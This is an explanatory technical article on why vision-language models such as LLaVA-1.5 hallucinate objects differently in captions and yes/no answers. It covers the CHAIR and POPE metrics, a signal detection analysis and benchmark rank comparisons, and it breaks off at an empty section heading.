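# Generative and discriminative hallucination in vision-language models: why captions and yes/no answers disagree

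## The two kinds of hallucination and how each is measured

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. The model sometimes describes or confirms an object that is not in the image, an error called object hallucination. The same model can make this error in one task and avoid it in another. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that much of the research in this area still relies on. The model's detailed description of an image included a "clock mounted on the wall", although there was no clock. When the same model was then asked "Is there a clock in the image?", it answered "No".

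A model can also leave an absent object out of its description but say the object is there when asked about it. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 received two prompts about the same picture. Asked "What is happening in this image?", the model wrote that a man was hanging clothes on a line attached to the back of a moving car. This description, which the paper also presents as a hallucination, doesn't mention a traffic light. The picture has no traffic light, but when asked "Is there a traffic light in this image?", the model answered yes and added that the man was standing near it.

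### How the model gets from an image to a word

LLaVA-1.5 has three parts: an image encoder, a language model, and a small connector between them (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The encoder turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 visual features, or 576 in all (*Imp*, 2024). Each feature is a list of numbers, which the connector converts into the format the language model uses for words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the result as a short sequence of "visual words". These come before the user's text, and the language model processes them like any other context. These units are generally called tokens; a text token is a word or a piece of one.

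The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. At step t it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(yₜ | v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here v is the image, q is the user's text, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the model has already generated. The same formula applies to captions and yes/no answers, but its inputs differ a good deal.

In the yes/no question, q contains the word "clock", so the user has chosen the object. The model's first token is normally the answer, "Yes" or "No", and the model has not yet written anything that could influence that choice. In the caption task, q is something like "Describe this image in detail." and names no object. The word "clock" may come up after the model has written fifty-nine tokens, perhaps ending in "and on the wall there is a". The alternatives to "clock" are then "painting", "mirror" and the rest of the vocabulary. The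 model also has to choose which objects to name and when to stop, so a caption can omit the clock without denying that there is one.

### What the two terms cover

A generative hallucination is an object hallucination in free-form text such as a caption. A discriminative hallucination is a wrong answer to a closed question about a named object, especially a "Yes" for an object that is absent. The terms come from the tasks used to test models. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests both kinds, separates a "generative task" from a "discriminative task". *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) classifies a test as discriminative if it restricts the possible answers, so multiple-choice questions also count. Kaul and colleagues call the generative kind Type I and the discriminative kind Type II, and describe the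 prompts that produce them as concept-neutral and concept-specific, respectively.

Both definitions depend on what the model asserts. "A bench for people to sit on" mentions people but doesn't claim that anyone is in the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, call such mentions non-assertive. They also include denials ("no cars are visible"), hedges ("possibly a remote control") and pictures of things ("a painting of a ship"). None of these is a hallucination, but the usual caption-scoring software counts them as hallucinations when the object is absent.

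### Measuring captions: CHAIR

The standard caption measure is older than today's models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* under the name CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions:

CHAIR_I = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

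Both need a list of the objects in each image. The measure uses COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 categories of object. The software splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and maps synonyms to categories, so that "player" becomes "person". It treats "hot dog" as a unit so that it doesn't count as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the COCO labels or one of the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources made the measured hallucination rate too high. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, while people write "table" for either. People also leave out many things that COCO labels.

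Three invented captions show the arithmetic.

| Objects in the photograph | Caption | Objects mentioned | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| person, sink, oven, refrigerator | A person stands at the sink, next to an oven, under a clock. | 4 | 1 (clock) |
| dog, bicycle | A dog waits beside a bicycle. | 2 | 0 |
| laptop, cup, keyboard | A laptop sits between a cup and a book, with a mouse to one side. | 4 | 2 (book, mouse) |

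The captions mention ten objects, three of which are absent from the images, so CHAIR_I is 3/10, or 30%. Two of the three captions contain an error, so CHAIR_S is 2/3, or 67%. If the third caption had left out the mouse, CHAIR_I would have dropped to 2/9, or 22%, and CHAIR_S would have stayed at 67%.

Not all published CHAIR figures are calculated this way. Wang and colleagues compute the share for each caption and then average the shares, which for these three captions gives (25% + 0% + 50%)/3 = 25% instead of 30%.

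The captions leave out the refrigerator and the keyboard, but this doesn't affect either version of CHAIR. Rohrbach and colleagues chose this design because a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything. To measure omissions, AMBER adds Cover, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. The three invented captions score 3/4, 2/2 and 2/3, an average of 81%.

Recent models hallucinate much less in captions than LLaVA-1.5 does. Hsu and colleagues had five models describe 2,000 COCO images each and excluded non-assertive mentions. Of the objects that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 asserted, 28.2% were absent, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The study checked presence against the COCO labels alone. According to the 2018 finding, this raises all five rates somewhat, but it can hardly explain so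 large a gap.

### Measuring answers: POPE

For yes/no questions the usual test is POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, from Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They picked 500 COCO images, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each one on the pattern "Is there a clock in the image?". Three of the six concern objects that are present, three concern objects that are absent. The absent ones come from one of three methods of selection, and each method gives a separate set of 3,000 questions:

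- **Random:** any categories that are not in the image.
- **Popular:** the three most frequent categories in the whole collection that this image lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the three categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image, but are missing from it.

For a photograph that shows a keyboard but no mouse, the adversarial method may well produce a question about a mouse. Such a question exploits the model's language prior, which is what the model expects from text patterns alone.

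POPE counts "Yes" as the positive answer. The table lists the five measures and gives the percentages on the adversarial questions for an imaginary model that always answers "Yes" and for InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original test.

| Measure | Definition | Always "Yes" | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 50.0 | 74.4 |
| Precision | correct "Yes" answers ÷ all "Yes" answers | 50.0 | 67.7 |
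| Recall | correct "Yes" answers ÷ questions about present objects | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 66.7 | 78.5 |
| Yes rate | "Yes" answers ÷ all questions | 100.0 | 69.0 |

Some real models behave much like the imaginary one. One of the five, MultiModal-GPT, answered "Yes" to every popular and adversarial question, and the first LLaVA did so for 99% of the adversarial ones. This tendency to answer "Yes" whatever the image shows is called yes bias. Readers may mistake an F1 of 67 for a respectable score if they don't know that a model can get it without using the image, so the yes rate should be reported with it. Liu and colleagues attributed the first LLaVA's yes bias to a lack of yes/no questions in its training data. For LLaVA-1.5, they added question-answering data with the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", and made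 other improvements at the same time. In their own tests, F1 on the random questions rose from 76.3 to 87.3.

The rate of discriminative hallucination is the share of absent objects that the model affirms. None of the five measures is this rate, but it can be calculated from the yes rate and recall. Half of the questions concern present objects and half absent ones, so the yes rate is the average of recall and the hallucination rate, which makes the hallucination rate twice the yes rate minus recall. For InstructBLIP, it is about 16% on the random questions, 31% on the popular and 45% on the adversarial, while recall stays between 93% and 94%. The rate is nearly three times as high on the adversarial questions as on the random ones, although the model and photographs are the same and only the choice of absent objects differs.

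AMBER also has yes/no questions, but it computes precision and recall for the answer "No". On its questions about whether an object exists, LLaVA-1.5 has a recall of 71.5%, so it wrongly answered "Yes" for 28.5% of the absent objects. On POPE, which computes recall for "Yes", the same figure would mean that it wrongly answered "No" for 28.5% of the present objects.

CHAIR and POPE percentages are not on a common scale either. The invented kitchen photograph contains four of COCO's 80 categories. Its caption asserts one of the 76 absent categories, yet its CHAIR_I is 25%, because CHAIR_I divides by the number of objects mentioned in the caption, which is four. POPE divides by the number of questions the tester chooses to ask, and would ask about three of the 76. The selection of objects and questions can change which model scores better, as the benchmark comparisons will show.

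### Putting caption and answer side by side

To compare the two behaviours properly, one has to take one object in one image and look at both. For an absent object there are four possible outcomes:

| Absent object | Answer "No" | Answer "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Caption does not mention it** | Correct rejection | Answer-only hallucination |
| **Caption mentions it** | Caption-only hallucination | Double hallucination |

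"Mentions" here means "asserts". The clock is a caption-only hallucination and the traffic light is an answer-only one. Both count as contradictions, meaning cases where a model's caption and its yes/no answer disagree about the same object, but the clock is the stronger contradiction because the model asserts it in the caption and denies it in the answer. The traffic light is a weaker one because the model falsely asserts it in the answer but only omits it from the caption, and short captions leave out many objects that are present.

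For a present object the errors are omission, when the caption leaves it out, and denial, when the answer is "No":

| Present object | Answer "Yes" | Answer "No" |
|---|---|---|
| **Caption mentions it** | Correct recognition | Denial only |
| **Caption does not mention it** | Omission only | Omission and denial |

Papers use these names inconsistently. *PatchGate* (2026) uses "object omission" for a visible object that is missing from a caption. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) uses "omission hallucination" for a wrong "No", such as when a model denies that there is a spoon in a picture of a person holding one. The table lists this second case as a denial.

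A model may recognise an object but leave it out of its description. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested for this by asking follow-up questions of models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. When a description left out a relevant object, they asked the model whether anything was at that spot (e.g. "in the hands of the person standing next to a wall") and then what it was called. If the model could name the object, it had recognised it but left it out, and if it found nothing there, it had failed to detect it. These questions have the advantage of not revealing the object's name. On their 200 images, the recent models made almost no errors of either kind, though the prompt had asked for a single sentence and told the models to skip objects that did not help explain the scene.

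### Which behaviour shows what the model perceives?

When a model's caption and yes/no answer disagree, which of them, if either, shows what the model perceives? "What the model perceives" here means the information about objects that it has extracted from the image, whether or not that information determines what it writes.

Researchers disagree about which task is more reliable. Chen, Yang and colleagues consider the answer to a question more reliable than the caption. They think that asking about a specific object weakens the influence of the language prior, and that the clock example shows the model can check for an object but fails to do so while writing a caption. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, report similar cases from LLaVA-1.5, including a dining table and a potted plant, and use the short answers to correct the long ones in training. Wang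 and colleagues, however, concluded from nine 2023 models, including LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V, that hallucination was more common in the discriminative task, because the wording of a question easily led the models to say yes.

The clock example doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. A model would answer "No" if it had detected that the wall was bare, but also if it had a general bias towards "No" and had detected nothing about the wall.

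## Why captions and yes/no answers could disagree

Some difference between the two tasks led LLaVA-1.5 to report a clock in one and deny it in the other. At least five explanations are possible, and they predict different patterns across many objects and images. They also differ on whether the model detected that the wall was bare.

### Four meanings of "perceive"

Information about an object passes through several stages between the picture and the reply, and it can get lost at any of them. "The model perceives the clock" can therefore mean four things:

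- **Encoded:** The image encoder's output contains information about whether there is a clock.
- **Readable:** The language model's internal states contain it too, in a form that a probe can pick up. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a fact, such as whether a clock is present, from those states.
- **Used:** The information influences the reply, so the reply could change without it.
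- **Asserted:** The model writes that there is a clock.

CHAIR and POPE measure only the content of a model's output, and a model can produce claims about an image without using one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses models that answer questions about an image confidently, and often correctly, when they have been given no image.

Conversely, a model can answer wrongly even when its image encoder has captured the relevant information. *NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder alone on POPE questions where the full model had hallucinated. The encoder still distinguished present from absent objects with high accuracy.

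*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) compared the visual information that six models encode with the information they use, in models from LLaVA-1.5-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and checked whether the model's most probable next token changed. On 83 images for which Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed, the token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases, depending on the model. Yet a probe on each model's encoder could tell the blurred images from the clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy. These results don't show that the models ignored an object, such as a clock, because a probe can detect blur without detecting the object. The object may also still be recognisable when blurred, in which case the answer should stay the same.

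A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as a main limitation of probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

Even when a model uses the image, it may not use the part relevant to the question. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which visual tokens had the largest causal effect on answers and found that many lay outside the relevant region. For example, a model could answer "Yes" to a question about a mouse because the image shows a keyboard, even though the spot next to it is empty.

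Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* draws on a strict notion of representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of internal activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can be wrong. The last condition separates two faults that produce the same false caption. The model's internal state may misrepresent a bare wall as having a clock, or the state may be correct and the process that writes the caption may fail to use it.

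### One body of evidence, two thresholds

The model may have the same information in both tasks but require more evidence in one than in the other before it says that something is in the image. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for yes/no judgements, makes this idea precise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

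Suppose that for each object category the model arrives at a single number, the strength of the evidence that the object is in the image. Among present objects this number follows a bell curve centred on d′/2, and among absent objects a bell curve centred on −d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model asserts the object if the number exceeds a threshold c. Then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

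where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. On POPE, the hit rate is recall and the false-alarm rate is the rate of discriminative hallucination. The sensitivity, d′, describes how well the evidence separates present from absent objects. The criterion, c, describes how much evidence the model requires, and a negative c means that it leans towards "Yes". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the distinction to hallucination in general: a model may lack the information, or it may assert too readily.

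The table shows this calculation for d′ = 2. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) classes this value as strong, using the same measures for yes/no questions about whether two pictures show the same animal. The last three columns assume a photograph with 3 of COCO's 80 categories and a model that applies its threshold to all 80.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Present objects asserted | Absent objects asserted | False share of assertions |
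|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.9 of 3 | 38.5 of 77 | 93% |
| c = 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.5 of 3 | 12.2 of 77 | 83% |
| c = 1 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 1.5 of 3 | 1.8 of 77 | 54% |

At the strictest setting, the model affirms only 2.3% of absent objects, but absent objects are so numerous that 54% of its assertions are false. On POPE, where half of the questions concern present objects, 96% of its "Yes" answers would be correct at the same setting. A large gap between caption and question scores can therefore arise even when the evidence and threshold are the same. Real captions contain fewer errors than this, probably because most absent categories, such as an elephant in a kitchen, produce much weaker evidence than a single bell curve implies.

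The same arithmetic suggests that a model should be stricter when captioning than when answering yes/no questions. A model that asserted an object only when it was more likely to be present than absent would set c at 0 for POPE's evenly split questions, but at ln(77/3)/2, or about 1.6, for the photograph with 3 present and 77 absent categories. Its captions should therefore omit some objects that it would affirm if asked. LLaVA-1.5 did this with the traffic light, but the clock shows the opposite pattern.

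The main prediction is that a single difference in thresholds can produce caption-only hallucinations or answer-only ones, but not both. Let x be the strength of the evidence for an absent object in an image, the same in both tasks. The caption asserts the object if x exceeds the caption threshold, and the answer is "Yes" if x exceeds the answer threshold. A caption-only hallucination therefore requires x to lie between a lower caption threshold and a higher answer threshold, and an answer-only hallucination requires the opposite order. With d′ = 2, a caption threshold of 1 and an answer threshold of 0, the model hallucinates 13.6% of absent objects only in the answer and none only in the caption. It omits 34.1% of present objects from the caption while affirming them in the answer, and it never does the reverse.

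The argument doesn't require the evidence to follow bell curves, which matters because *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that the evidence in language models has unequal spreads for its two classes, whereas the simple formulas assume equal spreads. But the argument does assume there is no noise. Suppose the evidence used in each task has its own error, so that the two values for an object correlate at 0.8. With the same thresholds, about 0.2% of absent objects become caption-only hallucinations, or roughly one in twelve of the false objects in the captions. Answer-only hallucinations still make up 13.8% of absent objects.

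Different thresholds for different objects could produce both kinds of disagreement without noise. A model might need little evidence to write "clock" in a kitchen scene and a lot to write "traffic light" in a street scene. But a caption threshold that depends on which objects usually appear together is a language prior, so this version of the explanation merges with the one about priors below.

Both quantities can be estimated from published scores. If z is the inverse of Φ, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and c is −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. InstructBLIP's POPE results give a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of −0.25 on the random questions, but 1.6 and −0.7 on the adversarial ones. c changes because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and harder absent objects move that midpoint. The change therefore looks like a shift towards "Yes", even though the model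 and the wording are the same. For this reason, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, warn against comparing criteria across benchmarks.

Their own study, on text-only models, also separates two kinds of threshold: reluctance to approve and preference for a particular word. The researchers asked models whether using a tool in a given situation was wise, then reversed the question so that "No" meant approval. In 4 of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to approve was mostly a preference for the word "No". The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers allowed for this preference. A similar preference could distort yes/no answers about an image without affecting captions, which normally contain neither "Yes" nor "No".

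### Chance

Language models often pick each token at random according to its probability, so a model can contradict itself even when the task stays the same. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose a model mentions an absent clock in 30% of its captions for a photograph and also answers "Yes" to the clock question 30% of the time. If sampled independently, a caption and an answer will disagree in 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of trials. Two captions will disagree just as often, and so will two answers. A 42% disagreement rate between the tasks would therefore not be evidence of a difference between them, and a fair test has to compare that rate with the rate when the model repeats the same task. If chance is the whole explanation, disagreement should be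 no higher between tasks than within them, and captions that mention the clock paired with a "No" should be as common as captions that omit it paired with a "Yes".

The choice of which objects to ask about can also mislead. In this example, a tester who asks only about objects the captions falsely mention would get a "No" 70% of the time. The answers would look far more accurate than the captions, although both have the same error rate. The tester can avoid this by asking about every absent object, or by including objects that got a false "Yes" as well as those falsely mentioned.

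Developers can switch off the randomness by having the model always take the most probable token, but then repeating the task word for word gives perfect agreement and is useless as a baseline. Slightly rewording the task works better, because a small change can flip the answer when "Yes" and "No" are almost equally probable. Using the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, for both tasks also matters. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that changing it shifted sensitivity and criterion together.

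### Language priors and accumulated text

Chen and colleagues, who reported the clock example, attribute it to "language inertia", in which plausible patterns of language override the image while the model is writing. Han and colleagues hold a similar view and add that a long caption leaves more room for these patterns than a short answer does. Once the model has written "and on the wall there is a", the next words have to name something, even if the wall is bare.

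Length alone makes a caption more likely to contain an error. If each sentence independently has a 5% risk of introducing a false object, an eight-sentence caption has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of containing at least one. A yes/no answer carries that risk only once. This explains why long captions often contain some error, but not why a model mentions a particular object in a caption and answers "no" when asked whether it is present.

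This requires the earlier text to change the later risk. Suppose the first false object raises the risk in each following sentence from 5% to 15%, perhaps because mentioning a false desk makes a false lamp more likely. The share of captions with an error stays at 34%, since it depends only on whether a first error occurs, but the average number of sentences with an error rises from 0.40 to 0.53. The effect would leave CHAIR_S unchanged but could raise CHAIR_I. CHAIR_S would rise too in a subtler case that Chen and colleagues describe, in which an early word is harmless in itself but steers the caption towards a later error.

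If language priors cause hallucinations, the hallucinated objects should fit the scene and the preceding text, disappear when that text changes, and remain when the image is removed. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the last of these predictions to sort caption hallucinations, counting one as language-based if the model would generate the same token with a blank image. The study found some hallucinations that met this test and some that didn't, so language priors can't be the whole explanation.

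Priors also affect yes/no answers. *NoLan* attributes errors on yes/no questions to them, and *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found that models answered "Yes" to a high share of such questions even without an image. The prior for a caption depends on what usually follows words like "on the wall there is a", while the prior for an answer depends on what usually follows a question. These priors can favor different responses about the same object, so a model could mention an object in a caption but deny that it is there when asked, or omit it from the caption but answer "Yes".

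### Naming the object in the question

A yes/no question names the object to look for, so Chen and colleagues trust the answer more than the caption. Naming the object may also suggest that it is present, since people seldom ask about objects unrelated to the picture.

A better search and a suggestion both make the model affirm more present objects, so recall rises either way, and only the answers about absent objects distinguish the two effects. A model with d′ = 2 and c = 0 has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. A better search might raise d′ to 3, which would raise the hit rate to 93% and lower the false-alarm rate to 7%. A suggestion might leave d′ at 2 and lower c to −0.5, which would also raise the hit rate to 93% but would raise the false-alarm rate to 31%.

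If directed search causes most contradictions, they should mostly involve false captions that the answer corrects, or captions that leave out small or inconspicuous objects. If suggestion causes most of them, they should mostly be false "Yes" answers about objects that no caption mentions, and they should become rarer when the question doesn't name the object. Questions about a location, like those of Murlidaran and Eckstein, direct the search without suggesting an answer.

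### Learned formats

A model's training data contains captions and short answers as separate kinds of text. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained LLaVA-1.5 with a specific instruction for short answers. A model could therefore have learned two ways of turning the same internal states into words, and one may work better than the other.

The most detailed evidence that training can do this comes from text-only models. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which are trained further to act as assistants. The models had to judge whether German texts were by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more likely to be by an AI than the AI texts, which is a negative d′. A shift of the threshold can't produce this, because a bias towards "human" affects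 all texts equally and leaves their order unchanged. The error must therefore come from how the model turns its internal states into an answer. Post-training lowered d′ by a further 0.34 on average.

In a second task, on whether negated statements were true, post-training had the opposite effect. Several base models had answered wrongly even though probes could detect the truth almost perfectly, and post-training corrected those answers. In one experiment, Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the training data. The answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted for chat messages. A fairly small amount of training in one format can evidently determine how a model reports what it represents, and can even reverse its answers.

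For vision-language models, this explanation predicts that training on one format, either short answers or captions, should change the output in that format but not the other, while probes find the same information as before. One result from Chen and colleagues suggests that the formats aren't fully separate. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 10,000 detailed descriptions from the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. The captions got worse on AMBER, and F1 on POPE fell below the original 85.9%, even though the new data contained only descriptions. More data made both worse. They think the descriptions contained details that the weaker model couldn't make out, so it learned to guess.

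### The same disagreement without images

Text-only models contradict themselves in similar ways, so the effect doesn't require an image encoder. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, report that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They call the two roles generator and validator. A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so in some tasks they asked for both a right and a wrong answer, and in others they had the model choose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent in 76% of cases on average and the smaller Alpaca-30B in 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 reached 95% on factual questions but only 62% on arithmetic puzzles that require planning. Tests of whether a model agrees with its own captions need the same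 precaution, since a model with a strong yes bias will confirm every object it has mentioned.

These consistency scores cover only what the model generated. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also looked at answers the model was unlikely to generate. Gemma-2-2B preferred "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was a relatively unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, "fruit" was the most likely continuation, but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The olive case resembles the clock example, except that here the yes/no answer is wrong and the generated text is right.

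Rodriguez and colleagues then tested directly whether both tasks draw on the same evidence by comparing the log-odds of the two responses, log(p/(1 − p)), over many pairs of words. If the tasks differ only in their threshold, pairs with a stronger "Yes" should also have a more likely continuation. For Gemma-2-2B the correlation was 0.76 over all pairs, but much of this came from the contrast between true and false pairs. The correlation was 0.55 among the true pairs alone and 0.45 among the false ones. If both tasks used the same evidence with little noise, these values would be higher. However, "mammal" competes with "dog" and "breed" for the same position in the sentence, so a low probability may mean only that a different word fit better. The same problem applies to captions.

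Researchers disagree about whether models are better at generating answers or judging them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models can produce expert-level output without a matching ability to understand it. The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, testing both free responses and choices between given answers. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at producing responses but did worse than people at choosing them. The paper suggests that this happens because training rewards models for reproducing text and encourages understanding only where it helps them do so.

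The claim is relative to people, and it doesn't mean that a model's free responses are more accurate than its choices. Accuracy in choosing also depends heavily on how hard the alternatives are to rule out. GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time against easy alternatives and 19% against hard ones. POPE scores similarly depend on which absent objects the tester picks. The study's image experiments are a weaker parallel to captioning, because one model generated the pictures and other models interpreted them.

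Kalai and colleagues argue that generating is the harder task, and they give a proof. Let V be the set of valid replies and E the set of plausible but false ones. A test draws half of its items from correct text and half at random from E. The classifier is the language model itself: it accepts a reply if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false replies. Then

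generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the replies above the threshold are about as probable under the model as in correct text.

Both kinds of misclassification imply errors in generation. If the classifier accepts a tenth of all false replies, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them more than a tenth of the time. If the classifier rejects valid replies that make up a tenth of correct text, a calibrated model puts about a tenth of its probability below the threshold. Valid replies below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that tenth belongs to false replies. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false replies each count for half of the test. If the classification error is 10% and false replies far outnumber valid ones, the model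 will generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

The proof doesn't cover asking the model a question. Its classifier looks up the probability the model assigns to a reply, whereas a yes/no question makes the model generate new text, which has its own biases. The model's yes/no answer can therefore be more or less accurate than this classifier.

Experiments confirm that a model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a small model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (round trips through a network that visit every point once) but never generated a correct one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on statements of invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. The models could verify the facts before they could state them, and when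 training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to state the facts before they lost the ability to verify them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap between verifying and stating real facts with modest coverage in public sources, such as basketball scores.

Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answers to some facts and continued the training. The models then stated only the new answer, but they also confirmed the old one when asked about it. Nothing in the training data had marked the old answer as false. As with the traffic light, but in text, this is a false "Yes" about something the model doesn't bring up itself. Training that teaches a model what to say but not what to reject is enough to cause this error, even without a low threshold or chance. The first LLaVA, whose training data lacked yes/no questions, may have had the same problem.

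## Comparing models across caption and yes/no benchmarks

Comparing many models can show whether captioning and yes/no answering depend on the same ability. If both depended mainly on how well a model detects objects, the two tasks would rank models in much the same order. If models differed mainly in their thresholds or in the formats they had learned, the rankings could differ. A developer might correct a model's bias toward answering yes without changing how it writes captions. Two studies that tested models on both tasks suggest opposite conclusions.

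### THRONE: little agreement between the rankings

Kaul and colleagues had 11 open models describe the 5,000 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set, using the prompt "Describe this image in detail." Each model contained a language model of about 7 billion parameters. To find out which objects were present according to each description, the researchers gave the text, without the picture, to a separate language model. They asked it whether the image contained a person, a bicycle, and so on through all 80 categories, for a total of 400,000 questions per model tested. Because any single model makes mistakes, they put each question in three wordings to three sizes of FLAN-T5, an open language model. They discarded the questions on which the nine answers differed, which were 2% to 4% of the total for most of the models tested.

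The main score combines precision, the share of asserted objects that are present, with recall, the share of present objects that the description asserts. The researchers compute both for each category, average them over the categories, and then apply a formula that gives precision more weight:

score = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

LLaVA-1.5 has a precision of 69.9% and a recall of 56.4%, which give a score of 66.8. A model can raise this score by hallucinating less or by covering more of the image, whereas CHAIR ignores coverage. When all objects are counted together instead of category by category, 31.9% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 described as present were not in the image. This is close to the 28.2% that Hsu and colleagues found by a different method. The best model, LLaVA-Mistral, had a rate of 13.2%.

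The researchers also ran POPE on the same 11 models and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation was 0.2. They then extended POPE to ask about all 80 categories in every image. With this version, called POPE-C, the correlation was 0.4.

Both of Kaul and colleagues' coefficients are positive, although they conclude that the two kinds of hallucination are "often anti-correlated". Eleven models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely. The approximate 95% interval runs from −0.45 to 0.71 for the coefficient of 0.2, and from −0.26 to 0.81 for 0.4. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate negative relationship, no relationship, or a fairly strong positive one.

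Comparing successive versions of the same model gives better support for the claim. Three of the 11 models are successors of three others, and Kaul and colleagues observed that the successors generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on THRONE. The lower THRONE scores appeared on COCO photographs but not on 5,110 images from Objects365, a collection with a larger vocabulary that none of the models had trained on.

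| Earlier model → successor | THRONE score on COCO | THRONE score on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter v2 → v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 → MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 → LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Only the LLaVA pair shows a large drop on COCO. LLaVA-1.5 ranks ninth of 11 models there but second on Objects365. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two image collections after excluding one model as an outlier. The published scores for all 11 models give a correlation of about 0.70, which is lower mostly because of LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA's developers built part of its training data from COCO's labels, so the COCO score may reflect how much a model retained from that data as well as how well it describes unfamiliar images. Description length can't explain the drop, since the median was 532 characters for LLaVA-1.3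 and 509 for LLaVA-1.5.

From LLaVA-1.3 to LLaVA-1.5, F1 on POPE rose from 73.0 to 86.1. Much of this gain came from a change in the threshold for answering "Yes". LLaVA-1.3 said "Yes" to 98.4% of the present objects, but its precision of 58.0% implies that it also said "Yes" to about 71% of the absent ones. For LLaVA-1.5, these rates were 90.8% and 20%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.6 to 2.2, while the response criterion (c) moved from −1.4 to −0.2. The model became better at telling present objects from absent ones, but the bigger change was that it became much less biased toward "Yes". Captioning doesn't require yes/no answers, so this part of the improvement is unlikely to have carried over to captions.

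### AMBER: strong agreement between the rankings

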